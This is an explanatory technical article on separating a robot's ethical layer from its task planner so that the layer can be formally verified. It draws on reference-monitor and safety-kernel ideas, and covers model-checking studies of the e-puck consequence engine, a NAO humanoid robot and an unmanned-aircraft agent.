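# Separate ethical layers in robots: the case for verifiable and auditable moral constraints

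## Why should separation make moral constraints easier to verify?

An ethical layer is a module in a robot's software that judges the robot's options by explicit ethical rules, called its code of ethics, and can block, choose or add options. It is separate from the task planner, the part of the controller that turns a goal into tasks or sequences of actions. Some roboticists favour this separation because it makes formal verification easier. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a precise specification.

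Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built an ethical layer for a small humanoid robot. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, they count it a key advantage of such a layer that engineers can verify it independently of the rest of the robot's controller. They state the point in a sentence. Spelled out, the reasoning behind it needs four premises:

1. Exhaustive checking is feasible only for small programs with discrete states.
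2. Programmers can write an ethical layer as such a program.
3. Every action of the robot passes through the layer.
4. No other part of the robot can alter the layer.
5. Therefore a proof about the layer constrains the whole robot.

A separate ethical layer can be proved correct because it is small. The proof also applies to the robot's behavior because every action passes through the layer and nothing else can change it.

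### Small enough to check

The usual method of proof is model checking, in which a tool searches every state that a program, or a model of it, can reach. A module with n yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ possible input combinations. Ten inputs give 1,024 cases, which a computer can check almost instantly. Twenty give about a million, and thirty about a billion. Checking every possible camera image is infeasible, because even a 100-by-100 image whose pixels are each either black or white has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

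A whole robot controller is hard to model-check. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, observe that the possibilities of continuous motion are huge and perhaps infinite, while high-level decisions move through a discrete space. A decision-maker usually needs to know only whether a sensor reading has crossed a threshold, which the control software can report as a yes or a no. Bremner and colleagues had to redesign their ethical layer to benefit from this. An earlier version reduced the predicted results of each option to a single score, and arbitrary numbers tend to give a model checker an infinite or very large space to search. They replaced the score with comparisons, such as whether one task leaves a person in less danger than another.

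The work needed to check an ethical layer depends heavily on how many options it compares, even when every comparison has a yes-or-no answer. Five candidate tasks make ten pairs, and comparing each pair on four measures takes at least forty answers. Forty yes-or-no answers can combine in about a trillion ways, before contradictory combinations are discarded.

Separation helps verification only if engineers cannot exhaustively check the entire controller. The premise that the ethical layer can be discrete is more open to doubt. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes a hypothetical home robot that confirms that a smoker knows the dangers of smoking and from then on does not interfere. The rule is easy to write using a yes-or-no fact, "aware of the risk", but determining whether that fact holds is difficult and happens outside the program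 that the model checker examines. If a moral judgement cannot be reduced to such facts, the layer becomes as hard to check as the task planner.

### The reference monitor

The same idea appeared in computer security decades earlier. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, dealt with computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The threat was that a user with a legitimate account could write a program to take over the operating system. "Tiger teams" that tried to break into such systems had so far always succeeded, and a failed attempt would not have shown whether the system was secure.

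Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The monitor must be tamperproof, be invoked on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson showed that the Honeywell 635 fell short of this. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but for input and output the program called the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the register's check switched off. The supervisor could not serve as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

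In *Critical System Properties*, Rushby (1993) restates the requirements as correct, complete and tamper-proof, and explains that meeting them allows the rest of the system to be completely untrusted with regard to security. The hope is that the same will hold for robots, with a task planner in place of the untrusted user.

On a robot, completeness means that the layer checks every movement. Bremner and colleagues put theirs between the software that proposes tasks and the software that turns a task into motor actions, so every task goes through it. However, their robots also stop automatically within half a metre of each other or of an object, a lower-level reflex that the layer simulates but does not control. Anderson counted programs that bypass the monitor as part of the security apparatus and held them to the same standards of protection and smallness. Applied to a robot, this rule covers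 collision avoidance, emergency stops and any manual override. Without completeness, the proof still holds for the layer but does not cover actions that bypass it.

Tamper-proofing means the planner cannot rewrite the layer's code of ethics, and the code's numerical thresholds need as much protection as its rules. In the design of Bremner and colleagues, a high threshold for danger to the robot makes the robot more prone to self-preservation. A planner able to raise that threshold could change the robot's conduct without changing any rules, and the robot would then be running a different program from the one that was verified. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict safeguard in a design for a robot that inspects nuclear facilities, whose safety system runs in parallel with the control system and must be physically separate from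 it.

Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, complained that security kernels, the operating-system cores that implement a reference monitor, tend to be large, complex and unstructured. One reason, according to Rushby's later survey, is that achieving acceptable speed usually requires putting other functions in the kernel, while some security functions end up outside it as "trusted processes". Yet according to Klein et al. (2014), nothing protects a system from faults in its kernel, and any single bug there can cause arbitrary damage.

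The ethical layer of Bremner and colleagues is also larger than the part they proved correct. It contains a simulator that predicts the outcome of each task, a planner for additional tasks, an ethical decision module that applies the rules and chooses a task, and an ethical black box that keeps a log. They model checked only the ethical decision module, so the simulator is, in the older vocabulary, trusted without proof.

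### What a kernel can guarantee

A monitor is well suited to protecting secrets, because this only requires forbidding things. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether a kernel could also guarantee safety, and concluded that it can prevent certain faults of commission, in which a system does what it should not. It cannot prevent faults of omission, in which the system fails to do what it should, because it influences the rest of the system only by withholding facilities. For example, a kernel can make processes run in the order "ready, aim, fire", but it cannot make any of them do its job properly. A duty to rescue someone therefore fits this model less easily than a ban on injuring them.

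Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, applied Rushby's theory to a road junction. The theory sets two conditions. The safety property P may refer only to variables under the kernel's control, and P must survive anything that the rest of the software does:

∀α ∈ op\*: P(α)

Here op\* is the set of all sequences of operations, inside or outside the kernel, and the formula requires P to hold for every such sequence α. For the junction, P includes the requirement that at least one of any two conflicting directions shows red. The kernel holds the record of the lights and makes every change to them, so no request from the rest of the controller, whose source code can exceed ten megabytes, can turn the lights green for two conflicting directions. Wika and Knight recommend safety kernels in *A Safety Kernel Architecture* because engineers can then verify properties of a small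 kernel instead of large amounts of application software.

Ammann's kernel also enforces the delays that a traffic engineer has chosen for each junction. If these are four seconds of yellow and two more before conflicting traffic may go, the kernel rejects a change after five seconds. The standard hardware safety unit outside the controller would allow it, because that unit tests only for a general minimum of 2.6 seconds. But the kernel controls only commands, and P is a statement about commands, so a short circuit can still light two greens at once, and only the hardware unit detects that.

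The restriction to controlled variables sharply limits what can be proved about robots. An ethical layer controls which task goes to the motors, not what happens to people, so "no person comes to harm" cannot be proved of it. A provable version has to be something like "the layer never passes on a task if the predictions it has received indicate that the task would leave a person in danger and another available task would not."

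### From the layer to the robot

Engineers get from a statement about one component to a statement about the whole machine by assume-guarantee reasoning. A component assumes certain things about its surroundings and, given those, guarantees something about its own output. Farrell and colleagues call this a fundamental pattern in the specifications that people write for verification. Let L be the ethical layer, i its inputs and L(i) the task that it passes on. Then:

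- **Guarantee (G):** for every i, the code of ethics permits L(i), given i.
- **Assumption (A):** i truly describes the robot's options and their consequences.
- **Execution (E):** the robot carries out L(i) and nothing else.
- **Conclusion:** the robot carries out only tasks that the code of ethics permits in the actual situation.

Model checking establishes the part of G that depends on the ethical decision module. It needs no model of the robot's surroundings, such as a street or kitchen, because the checker tries every combination of inputs, plausible or not. A and E remain assumptions until someone supports them by other means, such as sensor tests, simulation or analysis of the control software. The theorem about the whole robot therefore shows only that the robot keeps to its code if A and E hold, not that the code is good.

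Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a robot that searches for survivors after a disaster. Its decisions are made by a BDI agent, a program that applies rules to explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. A "belief" is a statement that the program has stored as fact. They verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The checker covered both the case where the sensors report a survivor and the case where they do not. The theorem holds even if the sensors miss a survivor deep under rubble. If we also assume that the sensors detect people accurately and that the motors work, we can deduce that the robot finds the person or the area really is empty.

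A second robot, which lifts rubble, shows how such results combine. If the lifter always eventually believes the rubble is clear after it sets out to free someone, then a message from the searcher about a trapped person eventually leads the lifter to believe that the person is free. Other engineers can separately study whether the communication link delivers messages. Failed proofs can also expose bugs. While trying to prove that a satellite would always return to its path, the researchers found some, including one that made the satellite try to move to two places at once.

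The argument also has a probabilistic form, for people who doubt that any proof is beyond error. *Reasoning about the Reliability* considers a system with a complex channel, A, that sometimes fails, and a second channel, B, that may contain no fault at all. If p_A is the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect, then the probability that the system fails on a random demand is at most p_A × p_B. For example, if A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B has a flaw, the bound is 1 in 100,000. Size matters here again, because it is hard to believe that a large program may be perfect. However, the simple product assumes that both probabilities are known, and an assessor's doubts about the two may be correlated. The analysis extends to systems in which one channel monitors another, which is closer to the role of an ethical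 layer.

### Replacement, revision and division of labour

Because G covers every possible input, the proof does not depend on how the task planner produces its proposals. A manufacturer can replace the planner and keep the proof, provided that the new planner describes its options in the same terms and still cannot bypass the layer. This helps less in the design of Bremner and colleagues, whose simulator includes a model of the robot's controller. Replacing the controller means building a new model and checking that its predictions are accurate.

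The ethical layer's independence also depends on what it requires of the robot's controller. In an earlier design, the controller had to propose all possible tasks so that the layer would have an ethical one to choose. Bremner and colleagues object that changing the core controller this way gives up the benefit of a layer that engineers can test independently, so they moved the search for ethical alternatives into the layer.

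A code of ethics is easier to revise when it sits in one module. Bremner and colleagues used Asimov's three laws of robotics as a test code, then added two lower-priority rules for intercepting a person on the way to danger. If the danger is far off, the robot should prefer a meeting point it can reach well ahead of the person. If the danger is close, it should prefer a short walk, because it might fall over while walking. Such a change requires a new proof of the module but not of the planner. However, the new rules depend on waiting time and walking distance, so the simulator must also be revised to supply both figures. A rule about free will would require changes beyond these, since, as Dennis and Fisher remark, simulation is a poor way to establish risks of that kind.

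Dennis and Fisher propose dividing the work among more components. In their architecture, several "evidential reasoners", each responsible for one ethical feature of the situation, pass evidence to an ethical arbiter that makes the choice. One team can then verify the arbiter's reasoning while others test the accuracy of the evidence. They acknowledge that dividing these problems among components does not solve any of them.

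### The right reasons

Fisher and Dennis claim less for these proofs than that the robot will behave well. In an unpredictable world, they and their co-authors hold, nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing, but one can show that it acts for the right reasons. Fisher, Dennis and Webster express the idea in a formula:

B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ

B stands for "the agent believes", ◇ for "at some future moment" and I for "the agent intends". If the agent believes that achieving φ eventually leads to something bad, it does not intend φ.

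Their practical reason for settling on this is that no model of the real world is ever exact, so no proof can cover the real effects of an action. They also appeal to how people judge one another. We regard a person as acting safely if they consider all the available information and competently make the safest choice they can see. Aircraft certification usually goes further and just assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. With a BDI agent, an examiner can check the corresponding assumption, and can tell whether a robot chose a known danger or was misinformed.

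A robot that believes very little can easily satisfy the formula. If its danger sensor is dead, it may never believe that anything leads to harm, so it satisfies the formula but may still knock someone down. People hold each other to a stricter standard and blame a driver who did not look. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore split assurance into checking that the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs and checking that those beliefs are accurate. Their proofs address only the choices.

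The right-reasons claim directly supports separating discrete decisions from continuous control, but it does not require separating ethics from planning. The agents in the rescue and satellite examples pursued goals and selected plans, and model checking worked on them because they were discrete programs with explicit beliefs. Separating ethical rules from task planning as well is useful when the planner is too large or too opaque to check. Designers can end up with such a planner when they choose learned programs, which Farrell and colleagues say typically scale better than symbolic ones but are often harder to verify.

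## How has a robot's ethical layer been formally verified?

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield put the argument for separation into practice in two linked studies. In 2015 they model checked a rewritten version of Winfield's consequence engine, an ethical layer that simulates each available action and filters the actions by their outcomes. In 2019 they and Bremner verified the ethical decision module of a walking humanoid robot.

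### The e-puck trials

*Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) introduced the engine with an example in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The robot can turn left, carry straight on, turn right or stand still. The engine predicts the outcome of each action and scores it for the robot and for the person: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. Turning right scores 4 for both, because they collide. Every other action scores 10 for the person, who falls in. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot may choose the action that is safest for itself. Otherwise it must take the action with the least bad outcome for the person, so here it turns right.

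Winfield and colleagues tested the idea on small wheeled robots called e-pucks, with a second e-puck standing in for the person. The hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square that the stand-in could not detect. Twice a second, the engine simulated what would happen over the next ten seconds if the robot moved to each of about 30 points on a grid.

With one stand-in in danger, the robot diverted it from the hole in every run by driving close enough to set off the stand-in's obstacle avoidance. With two in danger, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs. It saved both in 3 of the 33 runs (9%), only one in 16 and neither in 14, according to *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post about the trials (Winfield, 2014).

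In those 14 runs the robot had time to save one stand-in, but it started towards one, turned towards the other and reached neither. The team had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between two people, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule. Many of the successes came from noise. The stand-ins never started at exactly the same time or place, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first and the robot dealt with that one.

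A proof about single choices cannot rule out dithering. Every half second, the robot can pick a move that is as good as any other for the two stand-ins, and the sequence of moves can still save neither of them.

### Rebuilding the engine for a model checker

The program on the e-puck scored each move by a weighted total of progress towards the goal and danger to the robot and the stand-ins, then chose the move with the highest score, rather than applying the rule in its simple form. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine as a separate Java component because their model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), works on Java programs. AJPF runs a program, backtracks to each point where an input could have been different, and tries the alternatives until none remain.

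The rebuilt engine simulates every available action and then filters the actions for one type of actor at a time, in a fixed order of priority: humans, then robots. For actor type h it keeps the set

{a ∈ A : S_h(a) ≤ S_h(a′) for every a′ ∈ A}

Here A is the set of actions still under consideration, and S_h(a) is the sum of the severity scores of everything the simulation predicts will happen to h if the robot takes action a. The robot's ordinary controller then picks the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal.

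Suppose that a person is walking towards the hole and the robot has three actions:

| Action | Prediction for the human | Score | Prediction for the robot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | Falls in | 10 | Safe | 0 |
| Block the path from the near side | Collision | 4 | Collision | 4 |
| Block the path from the far side | Collision | 4 | Collision, then falls in | 14 |

Filtering by the outcome for humans removes "stand still". Filtering the remaining two options by the outcome for robots removes the far-side block, so the robot blocks the path from the near side. If the near side were out of reach, the robot would block from the far side and fall in. Adding the two scores would have favoured standing still, by 10 to 18, but in this engine no benefit to the robot can make up for a worse outcome for the human. Dennis and colleagues count this as a limitation, since their language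 cannot express, for example, that a robot may move slightly too close to a person if this prevents its own destruction.

The engine scores each action by adding up its outcomes for every human, because several people may be in danger. An earlier draft used only the worst outcome for any human, so an action that lost one person scored no better than one that lost two. The Verifiable Autonomy project (2014), which funded the work, recorded the change to sums in its open notebook on 1 October 2014.

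### The grid model and its odd probability

Dennis and colleagues first tested the engine in a simulated five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle, a world small enough to search completely. The robot could reach any square in one step. Two humans each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step.

AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because sometimes they did. In some positions, the hole lay between the robot and a human, and the robot could not reach the human in a straight line without falling in itself. AJPF did prove a conditional statement, which Dennis (2023) later put into words in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*: if the robot can always find a safe path to a human it believes is in danger, that human does not fall.

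To get probabilities, the researchers exported the grid model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. The results showed that human 1 never falls. The 2015 paper gives the probability that human 2 falls as 0.71875. The notebook suggests that this is a mistake, because the query that returned 0.71875 there computes the probability that human 2 *never* falls. The probability of a fall would then be 0.28125.

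Neither reading matches the results of the e-puck trials. Human 1 is always safe in the model, so at least one human always survives, but at least one survived in 58% of the physical runs. If the notebook is right, both humans survive in 71.9% of the model's cases, compared with 9% of the physical runs.

The model left out most of the factors that had decided the outcomes of the runs with physical robots. An e-puck takes time to cross the arena and can arrive too late, but the modelled robot can reach any square on the grid in a single step. The robots standing in for humans had moved steadily towards the hole, with small differences in starting time and direction, while the modelled humans moved or stayed at random. Human 2's falls in the model were also an artefact, because the robot always moved first to the same far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, which put the hole between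 it and human 2. Dennis and colleagues note that choosing randomly among equally good squares would have changed the result.

### Checking the engine in isolation

Dennis and colleagues obtained a more general result by removing the grid. They wrote an environment that gave the engine four unnamed actions and generated arbitrary predictions for them. Each action could be assigned any combination of four outcomes, including none: the human falls in, the robot falls in, the human collides with something, or the robot collides with something.

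That gives 2⁴ = 16 possible predictions for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four together. AJPF explored all of them, including some that no real scene would produce. The engine also had to store its predictions and selected actions as beliefs, because AJPF's specification language could refer only to beliefs and similar mental states.

The main property they proved is that if the engine selects action a₁ and predicts that a₁ will leave the human in the hole, it also predicts that result for the alternatives, a₂, a₃ and a₄. They also proved that if the engine selects an action that drops the robot in the hole, every alternative involves the human or the robot falling, or the human colliding with something. According to the notebook, checking one such property took almost two hours.

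The scores explain why the main property should hold. An action that does not drop the human in the hole scores at most 4 for humans, so it would eliminate any action that scores 10 or more. The model checker confirmed that the Java code does this for every input. It did not check the weighted totals in the separate program that had driven the e-pucks.

### The NAO robot

Bremner and colleagues concluded from this gap that it is hard to extract an accurate model from ethical code embedded in a larger Python program. They therefore wrote BDIPython, a library for building a BDI agent inside ordinary Python code, and a translator that automatically turns the agent's rules into a model for AJPF. The translator accepts only simple code. The action part of a rule must be a list of steps without loops or branches, and a function that compares two tasks must be a series of nested if-statements.

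They used the library on a NAO, a small humanoid robot, with a second NAO standing in for the human. In this experiment each candidate task was a place to walk to. The simulation module works out where the human is going by extending the human's line of travel and taking the object nearest to that line. It assumes that the human walks straight there, does not know which objects are dangerous and stops within half a metre of the robot. For each task it then calculates five figures:

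- the human's distance from danger
- the robot's distance from danger
- the robot's distance from its objective
- how long the robot would wait at the meeting point before the human arrives
- how far the robot would walk

If every task from the controller leaves the human too close to danger, the decision module calls the planner module for more options. The planner adds three points on the human's predicted path: the earliest point the robot can reach in time, and two more at equal intervals beyond it. The simulation module evaluates these too, and the decision module selects one task from the whole set.

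### Asimov's laws as a comparison

The robot's test code of ethics was Isaac Asimov's three laws, which come from fiction. A robot may not harm a human or allow harm through inaction. It must obey humans unless this conflicts with protecting them, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of those duties. Bremner and colleagues chose the laws because they are simple and well known, but did not recommend them for real robots.

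The module compares tasks by applying the laws in order. Of two tasks, it ranks higher the one that leaves the human further from danger. If they tie, it ranks higher the one that brings the robot closer to the objective the human has set, and if they tie again, the one that leaves the robot further from danger. If they are still tied, it applies the two supplementary rules about meeting points, which compare walking distance when the human is close to danger and waiting time otherwise. The module chooses a task only if that task beats every other.

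Two tasks tie on a measure if both are good enough, which depends on a threshold. Let v(t) be the distance from danger at which task t leaves the human, and th the threshold. Then t₁ is preferable to t₂ for human safety, written t₁ ≺hd t₂, when

v(t₂) < th and v(t₂) < v(t₁)

In most runs the threshold was 1.5 metres. A task that leaves the human 2 metres from danger therefore ranks equally with one that leaves 3 metres, but above one that leaves 1 metre, which ranks above one that leaves 0.8 metres. Without the thresholds, a tiny change in a sensor reading could change which task ranks highest.

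### Five runs

The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained one dangerous object and one safe object. The ethical robot walked at about 4 centimetres a second, twice as fast as the stand-in. For each set-up, Bremner and colleagues report one demonstration, which they describe as representative of several. The first four set-ups repeat experiments that Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) designed for an earlier ethical layer.

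| Run | Stand-in | Robot's objective | What the robot did | What it demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stood still | Dangerous object, with no command | Walked to the safe object | The robot protects itself when no other duty applies |
| Obedience | Stood still | Dangerous object, on the human's command | Walked to the dangerous object | Obedience outranks self-preservation |
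| Save human | Walked towards the dangerous object | Safe object, with no command | Intercepted the stand-in, then walked to the safe object | Human safety outranks self-preservation |
| Save human and obey | Walked towards the dangerous object | Dangerous object, on the human's command | Intercepted the stand-in, then obeyed | Human safety outranks obedience |
| Supplementary rules | Walked towards the dangerous object | Safe object, with no command | Intercepted the stand-in nearer the danger, after choosing a longer wait | Extra rules can change the choice of meeting point |

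In the "save human" run, the module compared five tasks: walking to either object or to one of three meeting points. Only two of the meeting points kept the stand-in far enough from danger. Both brought the robot within its own danger threshold, so the module chose the one that left the robot further from danger. The simulated walking times were inaccurate, and the robot approached the stand-in from the side instead of blocking its path. It still stopped the stand-in because the layer recalculated about once a second.

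The fifth run went more smoothly because the longer planned wait gave the robot time to get onto the path. But Bremner and colleagues had also cut the danger thresholds to 1 metre to suit the size of the arena. With the old threshold, the two meeting points would not have scored equally on danger to the robot, so the module would have chosen between them before it compared waiting times. The run therefore shows the combined effect of a new rule and a new threshold.

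### Three properties, and a problem with the formulas

Bremner and colleagues verified three properties of the decision module, one for each of Asimov's laws. For two tasks, they are:

- **Human safety:** if the module chooses task 1, then either task 1 does not put the human in significant danger or task 2 puts the human in greater danger.
- **Obedience:** if the module chooses task 1 although task 2 would bring the robot closer to the objective set by the human, then task 2 puts the human in more danger.
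- **Self-preservation:** if the module chooses task 1 although task 2 would be safer for the robot, then task 2 either takes the robot further from its objective or puts the human in more danger.

In the logic that AJPF uses, B again stands for belief, □ means "always" and P means that the Python program has calculated something. Write ≺ro and ≺rd for "preferable" on the robot's distance from its objective and from danger, and "chosen(t)" for the belief that t is the current task. The three statements then become:

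□(B chosen(t₁) → ¬P(t₂ ≺hd t₁))

□(B chosen(t₁) ∧ P(t₂ ≺ro t₁) → P(t₁ ≺hd t₂))

□(B chosen(t₁) ∧ P(t₂ ≺rd t₁) → P(t₁ ≺ro t₂) ∨ P(t₁ ≺hd t₂))

Two of the formulas in the accepted manuscript differ from these. The manuscript's human-safety formula ends in ¬P(t₁ ≺hd t₂), which would mean the chosen task is never the safer one for the human. Its self-preservation formula has ≺hd and ≺rd swapped. As printed, that formula applies only when the module has chosen the more dangerous task for the human. The human-safety property forbids that choice, so the formula would be true only because its condition is never met.

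Reading ≺ in the opposite direction would fix the human-safety formula but break the obedience formula, which is correct as printed. The manuscript's formal definition of ≺ also has its inequalities reversed, but according to the surrounding text, t₁ ≺ t₂ means that t₁ is preferable. In the supplementary material, Bremner and colleagues confirm that x ≺hd y means that y leaves the human closer to danger.

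The errors in the printed formulas are probably misprints. A model checker would quickly have found a counterexample to the human-safety formula as printed, yet the property was reported to hold. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, also restate the self-preservation result consistently with the corrected version: if the module selected a task that broke this law, every other available task broke one of the two higher laws.

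All three properties can be proved in a few lines from the definition of the comparison. For instance, if the chosen task is more dangerous to the robot than another, it must have done better on one of the two measures that come first. The model checker confirmed that the if-statements and the rule-selection process, as translated into Java, implement that definition for every input.

Bremner and colleagues verified the version for a direct human command, with the supplementary rules switched on. None of the five runs used that combination, since the first four had the supplementary rules switched off and the fifth had no command.

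### State explosion

With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states, and AJPF checked the three properties in 43, 48 and 52 seconds on a desktop computer. With three tasks, Bremner and colleagues stopped the check after a week without a result.

The reason is state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as a system gains inputs. For each pair of tasks, the verification environment could answer "better", "worse" or "tied" on three measures, and "better" or "worse" on walking distance and waiting time. That makes 3³ × 2² = 108 possible sets of answers per pair. The human may or may not be close to danger, which doubles the total. Since n tasks form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the number of input combinations is

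2 × 108^(n(n−1)/2)

This gives 216 combinations for two tasks, about 2.5 million for three and about 4 × 10²⁰ for five.

Many of these combinations are impossible. The environment generated the result of each comparison independently, so task 1 could be safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1, which cannot happen with distances. Bremner and colleagues therefore added the assumption that comparisons are transitive, so that if task 1 beats task 2 and task 2 beats task 3, task 1 also beats task 3. For three tasks, this leaves 19 of the 27 possible sets of results on a measure that allows ties, and 6 of 8 on a measure that doesn't. The total falls to 2 × 19³ × 6² = 493,848, about a fifth of the original number.

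They also had to assume that the overall comparison is transitive, which does not follow from the separate measures. Suppose that task 1 beats task 2 on human safety, task 3 ties with both, and the order on obedience is task 2, task 3, task 1. Then task 1 beats task 2 overall, task 2 beats task 3, and task 3 beats task 1. The thresholds on the real robot prevent this because tasks tie on human safety only if both are good enough, so task 3 cannot tie with both a task that is good enough and one that is not.

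With these assumptions, AJPF completed the three-task check. The model had 1,708,076 states, and the three properties took about 64, 73 and 76 hours.

### Proving that the robot does something

A module that never chose a task would satisfy all three properties about Asimov's laws, because each begins "if the module chooses". Bremner and colleagues therefore also tried to prove that the module eventually chooses one of the three tasks.

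Without the transitivity assumptions, the proof failed quickly. If task A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, none of them beats all the others, so the rule for selecting the best task does not apply and the module selects nothing. Impossible inputs caused the failure, not a fault in the robot's code. Once the assumptions ruled those inputs out, AJPF proved the property in about three days. The 2015 consequence engine did not have this problem because it compared numerical totals, and a finite list of numbers always has a lowest value.

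The three-task proof therefore depends on the transitivity assumptions being true of the robot. The supplementary material justifies them with informal proofs, which assume that no two tasks ever have exactly the same distance or time. If the two best tasks tied on every measure, the module would again choose nothing. Bremner and colleagues left removing this assumption to future work. They also point to a way to monitor a robot while it runs and detect inputs that break the assumptions behind a proof.

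The proof also covers only three tasks, whereas the module compared five in the "save human" run. Bremner and colleagues argue that checking three is sufficient because the planner adds three, but the module also compares tasks from the controller. A short argument by hand can extend the results about Asimov's laws to any number of tasks, because the chosen task must beat each of the others in a separate comparison. That argument assumes that the selection code works the same way for five tasks as for three, which AJPF did not check.

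### Later work on the limits

Bremner and colleagues attribute part of the computing that verification required to AJPF itself. AJPF is designed to check running Java programs, which takes more computing than checking a simplified model. They used it on a model of a Python program, so the extra computing did not let them check the code that ran on the robot. They proposed building a model checker for Python, or running BDIPython on Jython, a version of Python that runs on Java's virtual machine. In 2023 Dennis still listed the practicality of ethical reasoning as an open question. The MCAPL Project's software includes both the 2015 engine and the BDIPython verification, and Bremner and colleagues archived their verification files in 2019, so other researchers can repeat the checks.

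Both studies used a single order of priorities for every situation. Later researchers have made the rules depend on context. The MCAPL software now includes Juno, a context-aware reasoner. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes work by Ghosh and Smith that model checks ethical behaviour in changing environments and with several agents, using a drone as the case study. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) replaces agent programs with Petri nets, a mathematical notation for states and the transitions between them, and uses them to verify and validate ethical decision models.

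Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that the NAO proof showed only that the module followed its order of priorities, not that the order matched the values of the people affected. They now also recommend validation, in which developers decide the right action for a specific scenario and test whether the system takes it. They learned this was needed when a simulated smart home followed its ethical rules correctly and, as a result, failed to evacuate people from a fire.

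The 2015 engine simulates one action at a time, so it cannot detect when an acceptable move now will leave only unacceptable moves later. The NAO's layer also chooses a single task at each update, and the three properties about Asimov's laws apply to each choice separately. Dennis's 2023 list of open questions includes reasoning over sequences of actions, which a robot would need in order to stop dithering between two people.

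## What other agents have had their ethical reasoning verified?

Before they worked on the consequence engine and the NAO, Dennis and Fisher had verified the ethical choices of a program that controls an unmanned aircraft. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, they and their colleagues wrote the first version in Ethan, a language they created for BDI agents with an ethical policy. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) then extended the proof.

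### Ethics as a fallback

The aircraft normally follows plans that programmers wrote in advance and verified against the Rules of the Air, the legal rules for pilots. Ethan treats these plans as ethical by default and applies its ethical policy only when no plan is available or the available plans have failed. It then requests new plans from an external route planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate.

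The policy starts from four general concerns, in order of seriousness: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft, and do not damage property. Programmers turn these into specific concerns for each phase of flight, because whether a movement is dangerous can depend on the phase. For example, moving ten metres to the left might injure someone when the aircraft is on the ground, but not when it is in the air. Each specific concern has a numerical rank, with higher numbers for more serious violations.

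Let nₖ(p) be the number of concerns of rank k that plan p might violate. In effect, the agent considers plan p more ethical than plan q if, for some rank k,

nₖ(p) < nₖ(q), and nⱼ(p) = nⱼ(q) for every j > k

The agent compares the two plans at the most serious rank where their numbers of violations differ, and prefers the plan with fewer. A single serious violation therefore outweighs any number of lesser ones. Violations also have no degrees, so a slight risk of hitting a person counts as much as a near certainty.

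Dennis and colleagues took three scenarios from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off, and it turns left into the runway lights to avoid a member of staff on the right and a manned aircraft ahead. In another, the aircraft is low on fuel and lands on an empty public road because the alternatives are a field with people and a field with power lines.

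The remaining scenario begins with an unknown aircraft approaching head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the agent turns right, but the intruder keeps coming. Ethan does not try the same plan twice for the same goal. With no plans left, it asks the route planner, which returns three:

| Plan | Concerns it might violate | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | The rule to turn right | 2 |
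| Return to base | Do not collide with aircraft | 4 |
| Emergency landing | The 500-foot rule; do not collide with objects on the ground; do not collide with aircraft | 2, 3, 4 |

The agent turns left because the other two plans each involve a rank 4 violation. The intruder matches the turn. The two remaining plans tie at rank 4, but the emergency landing also involves a rank 3 violation, so the agent returns to base and escapes.

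The printed program for the brake failure gives damage to the aircraft rank 4 and a collision with a manned aircraft rank 1, the reverse of the ranks in the text. With those numbers, the comparison rule would send the aircraft straight into the manned one. The listing is probably a misprint, because the paper reports a left turn. But a proof that the agent follows its ranking would also hold for the reversed ranking.

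### The least unethical plan

In the first version, Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check the intruder scenario. The intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so the checker explored every order in which the plans might succeed or fail. They proved one property for each of the four concerns. The property for φ₃, the concern about objects on the ground, is

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

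If the selected plan violates φ₃, every untried plan violates φ₃ or φ₄ (the concern about collisions with aircraft). The model had 54 states, and each property took 21 to 25 seconds to check on a desktop computer.

These four properties do not guarantee the best choice. If the agent made an emergency landing instead of returning to base after the left turn failed, all four would still hold, because returning to base also violates a concern of rank 4. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option.

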